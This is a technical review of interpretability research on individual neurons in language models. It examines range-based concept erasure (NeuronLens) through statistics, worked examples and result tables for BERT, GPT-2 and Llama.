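All of these rules rank single neurons. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) argue that single neurons are poor units to rank, at least in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They compared its neurons with its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, which usually combine many neurons. The most important components explained the network more completely than the most important neurons, and people in a user study found the components easier to interpret.

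The AlexNet result shows that listing individual neurons can miss a pattern spread over many of them. It doesn't transfer directly to BERT or Llama, because AlexNet has neither attention nor a residual stream. But the same could easily happen in a residual stream, where single coordinates have no special role in the architecture.

Several studies from 2026 defend the use of neurons, but in those studies "neurons" refers to the units inside the feed-forward block. The block multiplies each unit's activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream.

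Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explaining a model's behaviour takes about as few of these units as it would sparse autoencoder features. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 units were enough to control the model's behaviour. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that a city is in. Small groups of units carried out individual steps, such as finding the state, and changing those groups changed the answer.

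Unlike the three scoring rules, their method for choosing units uses gradients, which measure how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in each unit. A unit with large activations on every input but no effect on the answer would get a low score.

In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues more broadly that most neurons have one main function and that earlier researchers mistook related uses for unrelated ones. For example, a well-known unit in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata attributes this to the unit detecting V-shapes. The companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, makes clear that these neurons are feed-forward units too.

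Cammarata considers a unit's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, found that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related ones, according to passages thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*. There, thezvi warns against comparing the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata could interpret in an earlier project, because the figures measure different things. The best available comparison is on GPT-2 XL, the older model used in that project. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

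Whether a neuron has one job depends largely on how "one job" is defined. One language-model neuron in the essay responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself". These are connected because "diy" contains "iy" and stands for "do it yourself", but "do it yourself" does not contain "iy". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

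Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, avoid some of this difficulty by examining what a unit adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. For example, one unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to unrelated references to John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" for both. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

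This helps interpretation, but erasing a neuron can still have side effects because a neuron with a single meaning can matter to several classes. For example, if the target concept were computer security and religion were an auxiliary concept, switching off the "John" unit would affect both.

The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reports that units chosen by both their inputs and their outputs can steer a model about as well as trained methods can. This is encouraging for neuron-level control, but the result again covers only feed-forward units. Haider and colleagues change residual-stream neurons, each of which adds up contributions from many feed-forward units. GPT-2 has 12 layers with 3,072 of these units each, so by the final layer nearly 37,000 units, along with the attention blocks, can have contributed to each neuron. Even if each unit had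 a single meaning, a neuron that sums them could still mix many concepts.

Cammarata's poles resemble activation ranges, since treating positive and negative activations separately amounts to giving each neuron two ranges that meet at zero. That would be enough for the translation-model neuron that Dalvi and colleagues described, which has positive values for present-tense verbs and negative values for past forms. It would not separate Business from Sci/Tech on neuron B in the toy example, because the means for those classes, 3 and 6, are both positive. Separating them requires a boundary between the two means, and it works only if the activations for each class stay close enough to their mean.

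## How a neuron's activations differ between concepts

Suppose the activations of neuron B in the toy example follow a bell curve with mean 3 on Business texts and another with mean 6 on Sci/Tech texts, both with the same standard deviation. Suppose also that the Business range extends 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the Business mean. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the range runs from 1.75 to 4.25 and includes almost no Sci/Tech texts. If it is 1.5, the range runs from −0.75 to 6.75 and includes about 69% of them.

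Range methods need a neuron's activations for one class to cluster in one range, and its activations for other classes to fall mostly outside that range. Haider and colleagues report both patterns, but their evidence that the classes' activations are separate is much weaker than their evidence that each class's activations form a bell-shaped distribution.

### Plotting activations by class

The researchers drew a smoothed histogram of each class's activations for selected neurons. For GPT-2 on AG-News, they plotted six neurons, two each from the top, middle and bottom of the max ranking for one class. The curves were roughly bell-shaped. Those for different classes were furthest apart on the top two neurons and overlapped most on the bottom two.

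On DBPedia-14, the researchers took 11 neurons that ranked in the top 5% for every class and compared their activations on four randomly chosen classes. Most of these neurons separated some of the four classes but not others, so the same neuron could be a good place to erase one class and a poor place to erase another. The max rule doesn't guarantee this pattern, since neuron 675 ranks highly for all four classes without separating them.

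### Texts near the edges of a range

The researchers also examined which texts produce low, medium and high activations within a class's range. Their published examples come from two Llama neurons on AG-News, number 1525 for Sci/Tech and number 2587 for Business. For each neuron, they took ten texts with activations at the lower edge of the range, ten at the mean and ten at the upper edge. They then asked Gemini Pro, a Google language model, which AG-News topics each group resembled.

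| Neuron | Lower edge | Mean | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1525 | World/Sports (a gene change turns mice into marathon runners) | Sci/Tech (a new chip from Sony, IBM and Toshiba) | Business (new prices for Wi-Fi hotspots) |
| 2587 | World/Sports (the US Army decides to pay Halliburton in full) | Business (UBS buys part of Charles Schwab) | Sci/Tech (Arm buys a chip designer) |

All of the published examples for neuron 1525 could plausibly be labeled Sci/Tech, and all of those for neuron 2587 could be labeled Business. The shift therefore seems to happen within the class, from typical examples to ones that resemble another class. One would expect this on neuron 1525 if the Sci/Tech curve lay between the Business curve and the curves for World and Sports.

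Sometimes the resemblance is only in the wording. One lower-edge text describes an IBM supercomputer beating a long-reigning champion. Another has a headline with a sports pun on Coach, a leather-goods company that was joining the S&P 500. The neurons may respond partly to vocabulary rather than topic.

These examples are weak evidence, because the researchers told Gemini Pro where in the range each group came from. A blind test on many neurons would be more convincing. The groups at the edges also show some of the least typical members of the class, since only about 12 of 2,000 texts would lie beyond each edge in a normal distribution.

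### Testing for a bell shape

To check the shape of the distributions across all neurons, the researchers calculated three statistics. Two of them use standardised activations:

z = (activation − mean) / standard deviation

skewness = average of z³

kurtosis = average of z⁴

Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive if the longer tail is on the right. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if extreme values are more common.

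The third statistic is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. It is the largest gap, at any value, between the share of activations at or below that value and the share a normal distribution would put there. Haider and colleagues treat a neuron's activations as practically normal if the gap is no more than 0.1, or 10 percentage points. Their results for GPT-2 are below, and they describe the Llama results as similar.

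| Dataset | Average skewness | Average kurtosis | Share of neurons practically normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | −0.001 | 3.21 | 99.2% |
| Emotions | 0.002 | 3.02 | 94.5% |
| DBPedia-14 | −0.001 | 3.94 | 97.8% |
| IMDB | 0.001 | 3.66 | 100% |
| SST2 | −0.008 | 3.20 | 100% |

The near-zero average skewness is weak evidence that individual neurons have symmetric activations, because positive and negative values cancel. If half the neurons had a skewness of 1 and the other half −1, the average would still be zero. Averaging the absolute values would avoid this. Average kurtosis can also hide differences between neurons. On Emotions it is almost exactly 3, yet that dataset has the largest share of neurons that fail the distance test.

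The 10% threshold is also lenient. With 2,000 texts, a conventional test at the 5% significance level would reject normality at a distance of about 0.02. The researchers reasonably consider this too strict for real data, since a large enough sample makes even trivial departures from normality significant. But a threshold of 0.1 accepts distributions that are clearly not bell-shaped. A flat distribution is only about 0.06 from normal, and so is an equal mixture of two bell curves with their centres three standard deviations apart, which has two clear humps.

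Haider and colleagues argue that these statistics would show if activations were scattered across disconnected clusters. The distance test could easily miss two clusters, but kurtosis gives better evidence against them. The flat distribution has a kurtosis of 1.8 and the two-humped one about 2.0, while every average in the table is above 3. Most neurons therefore probably have a single central hump for each class, some with heavier tails than a normal distribution.

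Roughly normal activations are unsurprising for residual-stream neurons, because sums of many small, fairly independent contributions tend towards a normal distribution. This could happen whether or not the neuron carries information about the class. A neuron with the same bell curve for every class would pass all of these tests, but no activation range could separate any of the classes.

### How much the classes overlap

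The paper's pairwise comparisons support its claim of limited overlap between classes only for some models and datasets. The researchers compared every pair of classes within a dataset using AUROC, the probability that a random text from one class has a higher activation than a random text from the other. An AUROC of 0.5 means neither class tends to have higher activations, and 0 or 1 means the classes are completely separate. The table shows the share of comparisons in each band of overlap.

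| Model | Dataset | Under 25% overlap | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | DBPedia-14 | 85.9% | 6.2% | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| BERT | Emotions | 56.1% | 17.9% | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| BERT | AG-News | 52.3% | 20.0% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | 66.7% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22.0% | 25.7% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| GPT-2 | AG-News | 22.9% | 27.0% | 25.7% | 24.4% |
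| Llama | DBPedia-14 | 26.8% | 25.4% | 24.2% | 23.7% |
| Llama | Emotions | 4.4% | 19.7% | 34.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama | AG-News | 17.9% | 26.5% | 27.5% | 28.1% |

"Limited overlap" is a fair description of BERT on DBPedia-14, where 85.9% of comparisons fall in the lowest overlap band, but not of Llama on Emotions, where only 4.4% fall in the lowest band and 41.7% fall in the highest. For GPT-2 on AG-News, the comparisons are spread almost evenly across the four bands. The paper lists the remaining partial overlap between distributions as a limitation.

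Fine-tuning probably explains much of the difference between models. Training BERT and GPT-2 on these labels encourages their final layers to separate the classes, but Llama had no such training. DBPedia's classes are the most separable in all three models, perhaps because articles about companies and plants have less in common than texts expressing sadness and fear.

Pooling all the data for Llama raises the share of comparisons in the lowest band to 43.4%. But the pooled comparisons presumably include pairs from different datasets, such as a news topic and an emotion. Such pairs are easier to separate, and separating them doesn't help a classifier that has to choose between four news topics.

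Even the lowest band includes pairs that a range would separate badly. The paper does not explain how it converts AUROC into an overlap percentage, but two interpretations are natural. If 0% means an AUROC of 1 and 100% means an AUROC of 0.5, then two equally wide bell curves with 25% overlap have centres about 1.6 standard deviations apart. If the percentage is instead the area the two curves share, the centres are about 2.3 standard deviations apart. A range extending 2.5 standard deviations on each side of one class's centre would include about 81% of the other class's activations on the first interpretation and 58% on the second.

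For one class's range to include only 5% of the other's activations, the centres would have to be about 4.1 standard deviations apart, which means an overlap below 4% on either interpretation. The table does not show how many pairs in the lowest band are that far apart. At 75% overlap, one class's range would include about 97% of the other's activations, so range masking would affect both classes almost equally.

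The number of classes also matters, because a selective range has to avoid all the auxiliary concepts. In Llama on DBPedia-14, 23.7% of comparisons are in the highest band, or about three of the 13 other classes for a typical neuron and target class. In BERT, it is about one class for every two neurons. If ranges work by using the separation between concepts, they should preserve more of Llama's auxiliary accuracy on DBPedia-14 than on Emotions.

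Measuring the shared area directly would make these comparisons easier to interpret. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) does this to find neurons that are specific to particular languages. If p and q are a neuron's probability densities for two languages, then

overlap coefficient = area under the lower of p and q at each activation value

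The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. If its activations had a standard deviation of 1.5, neuron B in the toy example would have an overlap coefficient of about 0.32 for Business and Sci/Tech.

The paper mainly criticizes earlier methods for looking only at the signs of activations. A neuron can have positive activations equally often for two languages even when the activations fall in clearly different ranges. This supports comparing whole distributions, although a neuron that separates languages may not separate news topics in the same language. Fereidouni and colleagues had already used another measure of separation, based on the Jensen–Shannon distance, for sparse autoencoder features.

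### Separation in early and late layers

Haider and colleagues also plotted the activations of six neurons from each of GPT-2's 12 layers on AG-News. In the early layers, the curves for different classes mostly overlap. They begin to separate around layers 5 and 6 and move further apart in later layers, which is one reason the researchers intervene late in the network.

This progression makes sense because they recorded activations at the last token before the label, a separator that is the same for every text. Its vector starts out the same apart from information about its position, so everything it contains about the topic has to arrive through attention, and little of that information has arrived by the early layers.

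The test for normality barely reflects this change. The share of practically normal neurons is 79% in layer 1, 95% in layer 2, and between 97% and 99% from layer 3 onwards, even though the plots show little separation between classes in layers 3 and 4. The pairwise overlap for every layer would be more useful, since six neurons per layer are a small sample.

In *Intra-neuronal attention within language models*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) also found little separation early in a network. They studied feed-forward units in the first two layers of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. For each unit, they took the 100 tokens with the highest average activations, grouped them by meaning into five clusters, and tested whether activations differed between clusters. Depending on the layer and clustering method, 18% to 31% of units showed a significant difference, compared with about 5% expected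 by chance. The share was higher in the second layer than in the first.

The clusters also overlapped heavily. The interval from a cluster's lowest activation to its highest contained, on average, between 4.5 and 5.1 times as many tokens as the cluster itself. With five equal clusters, the largest possible ratio is 5, so a typical interval covered almost all of the unit's 100 tokens. One unusual token can stretch an interval, so this measure can exaggerate the overlap. Still, it seems unlikely that a range could isolate any of these meanings.

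This result is compatible with the late separation in Haider and colleagues' plots, because it concerns single tokens, different units and the earliest layers. The study also covered only the top 100 tokens, so if a unit responded to one meaning with high activations and to another with moderate ones, this method would miss the second meaning.

### Meaning beyond the highest activations

Many methods for explaining neurons use only the inputs that activate them most. Range methods are based on the assumption that moderate activations matter too, and experiments on ResNet-50, an older image classifier, provide good evidence for this. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each of the network's neurons to zero in turn and measured the change in accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 images. They then calculated how much of a neuron's total effect came from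 the images that activated it most.

| Images with the highest activations | Average share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

High activations matter more than average, but most of the effect comes from outside the top 10%. Some neurons also respond to different things at different activation levels. Neuron 136 in the last block activates most strongly on snow and skiing, and less strongly on dogs and similar animals. A description based only on its top images would miss the animals, but different activation ranges could in principle distinguish the two subjects.

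However, Oikarinen and Weng model a neuron's activation as a weighted sum of concepts instead of dividing it into ranges. Under this model, a range may not isolate one concept. Suppose a neuron adds 5 for snow and 2 for a dog, with each amount scaled by how likely the concept is to be present. The activation is 2 for a clear photo of a dog on grass, but also for a photo with no dog and a 40% chance of containing snow. For a dog in deep snow, it is 7. A range around 2 would therefore include some snow scenes and exclude some dogs. News stories can also combine concepts, as when a technology company reports its earnings.

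The weighted sums only partly describe a neuron's activations. In ResNet-50's last block, their predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.38 on average. In the last layer of an image transformer, the correlation was 0.35 for feed-forward units but only 0.15 for the residual stream. Residual-stream neurons, the kind that Haider and colleagues change, were therefore harder to explain through recognisable concepts. That transformer classified images, so the gap may be different in language models.

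In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) separate a neuron's meanings without using activation ranges. They collect the texts that activate a neuron most strongly and ask OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe what triggers it. GPT-4o then splits the description into single conditions, and a clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings. Finally, GPT-4o rewrites each group's explanation up to five times, keeping the versions that best predict the neuron's activations on new text.

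The method found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Activations predicted from the explanations had an average correlation of 0.39 to 0.66 with the real activations. Rewriting accounted for about 0.05 to 0.10 of this correlation.

The counts depend on what the method treats as a separate meaning. For one Llama neuron, the three explanations are the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for particular institutions, and towns in general. Each is a special case of the next, so they look more like one broad meaning than three unrelated ones. Another neuron's explanations include plus signs that mark added lines in code, Python comments, and unfinished code, which are easier to see as separate.

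Liu and colleagues find all of these meanings among texts with high activations. If plus signs and Python comments produce similarly high values, a range at the top of the neuron's scale would include both. Liu and colleagues' method can separate the two because it compares the texts themselves, whereas range masking uses only the activation value.

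## Changing a neuron only when its activation lies in a range

The basic operation in NeuronLens, a framework from Haider and colleagues, is range masking, which sets a selected neuron's activation to zero only when that activation is typical of the target concept.

### The algorithm

The preparation takes place once for each target concept:

1. Collect activations by class at the chosen layer, and use a ranking rule such as max to list the salient neurons.
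2. For each neuron j on this list, compute the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of its activations on the target concept's texts.
3. Store the range from μⱼ − τσⱼ to μⱼ + τσⱼ, where τ is the range width.

At run time, the model processes a new text as usual up to the chosen layer. The activation x of each neuron on the list then becomes

φ(x) if μⱼ − τσⱼ ≤ x ≤ μⱼ + τσⱼ

x otherwise

and the model continues from the edited vector. In the basic version φ(x) = 0, though φ can also weaken the activation instead of removing it.

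Haider and colleagues set τ to 2.5, which covers 98.76% of a normal distribution. They wanted range masking to harm the target about as much as neuron masking does, so they could compare the two methods' side effects fairly. A very large τ would turn range masking into neuron masking, because every activation would fall inside the range.

The edit applies only to the token that yields the label (CLS in BERT, the last token before the label in GPT-2 and Llama). Haider and colleagues say they edit the penultimate layer, which in GPT-2 probably means the twelfth and last transformer layer, with the output step counted as the final layer. Their layer tests favoured layer 12, and the shape statistics in their main analysis of AG-News match those of layer 12 more closely than those of layer 11. If the edit is at layer 12, no attention block follows it, so the other tokens' unedited vectors can't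 restore information to the position that yields the label.

The method needs no labels for new text because it only compares the text's activations with stored numbers. If the list contains half of GPT-2's 768 neurons, the method stores 384 ranges, or 768 numbers, per target concept. It doesn't change the model's weights, so removing the comparison step restores the original classifier.

### Two stories worked through

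The invented example below has three selected neurons, with Business as the target and τ = 2.5.

| Neuron | Business mean | Standard deviation | Range | Activation on a Business story | Activation on a Sci/Tech story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 0.5 | 1.75 to 4.25 | 3 | 6 |
| Q | −2 | 0.4 | −3 to −1 | −2 | 1 |
| R | 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 to 6.5 | 4 | 5 |

All three activations on the Business story lie inside their ranges, so range masking sets all three neurons to zero. On the Sci/Tech story, only R's activation lies inside its range, so range masking sets R to zero and leaves P and Q unchanged.

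Near the output, each class score is roughly a weighted sum of activations, so setting neurons to zero removes their contributions:

new score of class k = old score − sum of wₖⱼhⱼ over the zeroed neurons

Suppose P and R each have a weight of 1 for both Business and Sci/Tech, and Q has a weight of −1 for Business, so its negative activation raises the Business score. All their other weights are zero. On the Business story, the neurons outside the list add 1 point to Business, 1 to Sci/Tech and 2 to World. On the Sci/Tech story, they add 0, 1 and 2 points, in the same order.

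| Text | Intervention | Business | Sci/Tech | World | Sports | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business story | none | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | Business |
| Business story | range masking | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | World |
| Business story | neuron masking | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | World |
| Sci/Tech story | none | 10 | 12 | 2 | 0 | Sci/Tech |
| Sci/Tech story | range masking | 5 | 7 | 2 | 0 | Sci/Tech |
| Sci/Tech story | neuron masking | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | World |

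The two methods have the same effect on the Business story, but only range masking preserves the Sci/Tech label. Zeroing R lowers Business and Sci/Tech by 5 points each, so Sci/Tech still leads Business by 2. Its lead over World shrinks from 10 to 5, and the model's confidence in Sci/Tech falls from 0.88 to 0.87.

In GPT-2 and Llama, the subtraction is only approximate even at the last layer. Both models rescale the whole vector before computing the scores, so removing large activations increases the effect of the remaining ones.

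### How much of another class a range removes

A range spares another class only to the extent that the class's activations fall outside it. If both classes have normally distributed activations with equal standard deviations, the share inside the range has a simple formula. Measured in standard deviations from the target's mean, the range runs from −τ to τ, and the other class's activations follow a bell curve with its centre at d. The share of them that range masking sets to zero is

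Φ(τ − d) − Φ(−τ − d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The table gives the result for three range widths.

| Distance between the class means (d) | τ = 1 | τ = 2.5 | τ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target itself) | 68% | 98.8% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 48% | 93% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 16% | 69% | 99% |
| 3 | 2% | 31% | 93% |
| 5 | almost 0% | 0.6% | 31% |

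At the usual width of τ = 2.5, if a neuron's class means are one standard deviation apart, the range includes almost all of the other class's activations. Even when the means are three standard deviations apart, it includes nearly a third of them. A narrower range would include far fewer, but it would also miss more of the target class's activations, almost a third of them at τ = 1.

These figures change when the classes have unequal spreads. If two classes have the same mean but the other class's standard deviation is twice the target's, a range with τ = 2.5 removes about 79% of the other class's activations. Range masking can therefore leave a neuron unchanged for a few of the other class's texts even when the class means are identical.

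### Each range as a weak detector

Each range contains the neuron's activations for about 98.8% of the target concept's texts, but on many neurons it also contains the activations for most other texts. No single range could reliably tell a business story from a technology story.

Together, the ranges can separate the classes much better. Suppose the 384 selected neurons in GPT-2 fall into four equal groups, in which the Business and Sci/Tech means are one, two, three and five standard deviations apart. Range masking would then zero about 379 neurons on a typical Business text and about 186 on a typical Sci/Tech text. If the neurons varied independently, almost no Sci/Tech text would have more than about 210 neurons zeroed. Real neurons vary together, so the counts would be more spread out, but they could still separate the two classes fairly well.

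In range masking, each neuron's test controls only that neuron, so the number of positive results determines how much of the hidden state changes. The method does not combine these results to decide whether a text is about business. In this example, a Sci/Tech text has about half of the selected neurons masked, and the classifier must predict the correct label from what remains.

The real losses on auxiliary texts may be larger. If each class's activations follow equally wide bell curves, the overlap that Haider and colleagues measured between classes in GPT-2 on AG-News implies that a range at τ = 2.5 removes, on average, between 60% and 93% of another class's activations. It may remove less from the selected neurons, since the highest-ranked neurons in the researchers' plots showed the clearest separation between classes. Even so, changing neurons only within a range probably causes a large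 part of the loss on auxiliary texts that neuron masking would cause.

The model may tolerate such losses because the neurons left unchanged are often useful. A neuron is left unchanged on an auxiliary text when its activation is unusual for the target concept, which is evidence that the text belongs to another class. In the worked example, P and Q are left unchanged, and both help distinguish the Sci/Tech story from typical Business stories. R has similar activations on the two stories, so losing it makes them little harder to tell apart.

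This argument is strongest for telling the target class apart from each auxiliary class. Telling two auxiliary classes apart may depend on different neurons. Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 3 on Business texts, 2 on World texts and 4 on Sports texts, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. The World and Sports averages are two standard deviations apart, but each is only one from the Business average. Removing activations in the Business range would therefore remove 93% of the activations from each of these two classes, and the neuron would lose most of its usefulness for telling World from Sports.

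### What happens as the range widens

Haider and colleagues tested 15 values of τ, from 0.3 to 4.5, with GPT-2 on AG-News. The table lists eight of them. Its second column gives the share of target activations that would fall in the range if the activations were normally distributed, and the other columns give the model's performance after the intervention.

| τ | Target activations in range | Target accuracy | Auxiliary accuracy | Target confidence | Auxiliary confidence |
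|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24% | 0.902 | 0.945 | 0.886 | 0.936 |
| 0.9 | 63% | 0.780 | 0.939 | 0.749 | 0.926 |
| 1.5 | 87% | 0.683 | 0.934 | 0.648 | 0.909 |
| 2.1 | 96% | 0.618 | 0.933 | 0.593 | 0.891 |
| 2.4 | 98% | 0.613 | 0.931 | 0.586 | 0.885 |
| 2.7 | 99% | 0.602 | 0.928 | 0.580 | 0.880 |
| 3.3 | 99.9% | 0.596 | 0.917 | 0.579 | 0.875 |
| 4.5 | almost 100% | 0.597 | 0.880 | 0.580 | 0.858 |

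Widening the range from 0.3 to 2.4 lowers target accuracy by 0.29 and auxiliary accuracy by 0.014. Widening it further to 4.5 lowers target accuracy by another 0.016 and auxiliary accuracy by another 0.052. At 2.4 the range contains nearly all of the target class's activations, so widening it further mostly adds activations from other classes.

Auxiliary accuracy falls little until τ reaches about 2.7, even though the formula implies that the ranges have removed many auxiliary activations by then. The delay may come from the neurons that separate the classes best. If an auxiliary class is four standard deviations from the target on one of these neurons, a range with τ = 2.7 removes about 10% of its activations, and one with τ = 4.5 removes 69%. The later losses would therefore occur in the neurons that had done the most to preserve the auxiliary labels.

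The researchers observe that auxiliary performance begins to decline after τ = 2.7. This is fair for accuracy, but auxiliary confidence declines earlier. It falls by 0.051 between τ = 0.3 and τ = 2.4, and by only 0.027 after that.

The sweep supports 2.5 as a sensible width but not as a precise optimum, because the gap between auxiliary and target accuracy stays at 0.32 or 0.33 for widths from 2.4 to 3.3. The researchers used 2.5 for all models and datasets in their main experiments, although a width that suits GPT-2 on four news topics may not suit Llama on six emotions.

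Target accuracy in the sweep levels off near 0.60, which is hard to reconcile with the main results, where range masking half of GPT-2's neurons lowers target accuracy on the same dataset by 0.849, to about 0.10. The paper does not state what share of neurons the sweep used, and a smaller share would explain the difference. Once the ranges contain practically all of the target's activations, widening them cannot suppress the target further, but selecting more neurons or better ones could. The best width might also be different with half of the layer selected.

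### The edges of a range

The effect of range masking changes abruptly at the edges of each range. Neuron P's upper edge is 4.25, so an activation of 4.24 becomes zero while one of 4.26 is unchanged. Two almost identical texts could therefore differ by more than four points on both the Business and the Sci/Tech scores.

The problem is greatest when an auxiliary class has its mean on the edge of the range. Half of that class's activations would then become zero, and the other half would keep their original values. A neuron that gave similar values across the class would now give two distinct sets of values, and the difference may have little to do with the texts' topics. With hundreds of neurons, each jump is a small part of the total, and many may average out. To see how much the jumps matter, one could test whether small changes of wording flip the label more often after range masking.

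The range's upper limit also leaves some of the strongest signals of the target concept unchanged. If high activations on a neuron indicate Business, the method does not change those more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. These make up only about 0.6% of Business activations on each neuron, so leaving them unchanged should rarely keep the classifier predicting Business.

When all the other classes lie on one side of the target, a one-sided range would work better. Suppose the nearest class is three standard deviations above Business and no class lies below. A range that includes every activation up to 1.5 standard deviations above the Business mean would include 93% of the Business activations and 7% of the nearest class's, while the standard range includes 98.8% and 31%. Haider and colleagues leave choosing a separate τ for each neuron to future work. A separate τ could narrow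 the range on neurons where another class is close, but the range would still extend equally far on both sides.

Range masking also treats every value inside the range the same way. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that an activation should change less if it is common in several classes than if it is typical of the target class alone. Their method keeps the window of 2.5 standard deviations but varies the size of the change within it, which requires knowing how the other classes' activations are distributed.

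### Labelled texts and new texts

Setting the ranges doesn't require many examples of the target concept. Haider and colleagues used 400 for each pronoun concept. If the activations were roughly normal, sampling error would then shift each edge of a range extending 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 20 examples, the shift would be nearly half a standard deviation.

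Under the max rule, both the ranking and the ranges depend only on texts from the target class, so one could prepare range masking for Business from a few hundred business stories, without collecting examples of World, Sports or Sci/Tech. But testing for side effects still requires texts from the other classes, because business stories alone can't show whether a range also contains most Sports activations.

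The model's original answers could also replace the dataset's labels for grouping texts. This would match the formal goal of erasure more closely and save the work of labelling. For BERT and GPT-2 on AG-News, the two groupings would be nearly the same because both models label most texts correctly.

A harder requirement is that new texts produce activations similar to those of the texts used to set the ranges. The overlap formula applies here too, with d as the shift in the target concept's own mean. If business stories from a new source shift a neuron's mean by one standard deviation, its range will contain 93% of their activations. A shift of two standard deviations would reduce this to 69%. Range masking uses no labels at run time, so it would not reveal that its ranges were outdated. Someone would have to check the classifier's predictions on newly labelled texts, or at least track how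 often activations fall inside their ranges on texts that the original model labels Business.

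## Results in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama

Haider and colleagues applied range masking and neuron masking to the same neurons in the same late layer of each model, so the two methods differ only in when they set a neuron to zero. They used the max rule to select 50% of the hidden state in BERT and GPT-2 (384 of 768 neurons) and 30% in Llama (about 920 of 3,072), and set the range width τ to 2.5. The table gives the average changes from the unmodified model on the three datasets with more than two classes.

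| Model | Dataset | Target accuracy, neuron masking | Target accuracy, range masking | Auxiliary accuracy, neuron masking | Auxiliary accuracy, range masking | Auxiliary confidence, neuron masking | Auxiliary confidence, range masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | −0.810 | −0.782 | −0.154 | −0.015 | −0.177 | −0.031 |
| GPT-2 | AG-News | −0.871 | −0.849 | −0.155 | −0.063 | −0.163 | −0.223 |
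| GPT-2 | Emotions | −0.735 | −0.737 | −0.103 | −0.044 | −0.103 | −0.046 |
| BERT | DBPedia-14 | −0.028 | −0.015 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.017 | 0.000 |
| BERT | AG-News | −0.271 | −0.261 | +0.012 | +0.013 | −0.074 | −0.009 |
| BERT | Emotions | −0.291 | −0.279 | +0.013 | +0.014 | −0.265 | −0.069 |
| Llama | DBPedia-14 | −0.992 | −0.986 | −0.912 | −0.663 | −0.445 | −0.354 |
| Llama | AG-News | −0.934 | −0.935 | −0.660 | −0.484 | −0.572 | −0.454 |
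| Llama | Emotions | −0.795 | −0.797 | −0.696 | −0.594 | −0.429 | −0.404 |

The drops in target accuracy under the two methods differ by at most three points in every row, so their side effects are easy to compare. In the abstract of the published version, Haider and colleagues conclude that intervening on activation ranges does substantially less collateral damage than masking neurons. This is true of auxiliary accuracy in GPT-2 and Llama, but the benefit varies widely, and auxiliary confidence in GPT-2 gets worse on AG-News.

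### GPT-2

Range masking worked best in GPT-2 on DBPedia-14. It lowered auxiliary accuracy by 1.5 points, about a tenth of the loss from neuron masking, and suppressed the target by only 2.8 points less than neuron masking did.

The results varied widely between target classes. The paper numbers its classes, and the names used here follow the datasets' standard order. When the target was written works, neuron masking lowered accuracy on the other 13 classes by 39.3 points, and range masking lowered it by 1.8. When the target was natural places, neuron masking lowered it by only 0.3 points, and range masking by 2.6. Neither method came close to erasing the albums class, and GPT-2 still labelled 85% of albums correctly after range masking.

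On Emotions, much of the benefit of using ranges came from two targets. Compared with neuron masking, ranges reduced the auxiliary loss from 12.5 points to 0.9 for sadness and from 24.0 to 12.7 for fear. Neuron masking did the most harm when the target was surprise, and there ranges reduced the loss only from 30.1 points to 28.0.

The AG-News average combines two good results with two poor ones:

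| Target | Target accuracy, neuron masking | Target accuracy, range masking | Auxiliary accuracy, neuron masking | Auxiliary accuracy, range masking | Auxiliary confidence, neuron masking | Auxiliary confidence, range masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | −0.920 | −0.919 | −0.231 | −0.019 | −0.224 | −0.008 |
| Sports | −0.926 | −0.912 | −0.253 | −0.054 | −0.257 | −0.069 |
| Business | −0.696 | −0.678 | −0.110 | −0.097 | −0.132 | −0.306 |
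| Sci/Tech | −0.940 | −0.887 | −0.024 | −0.080 | −0.037 | −0.510 |

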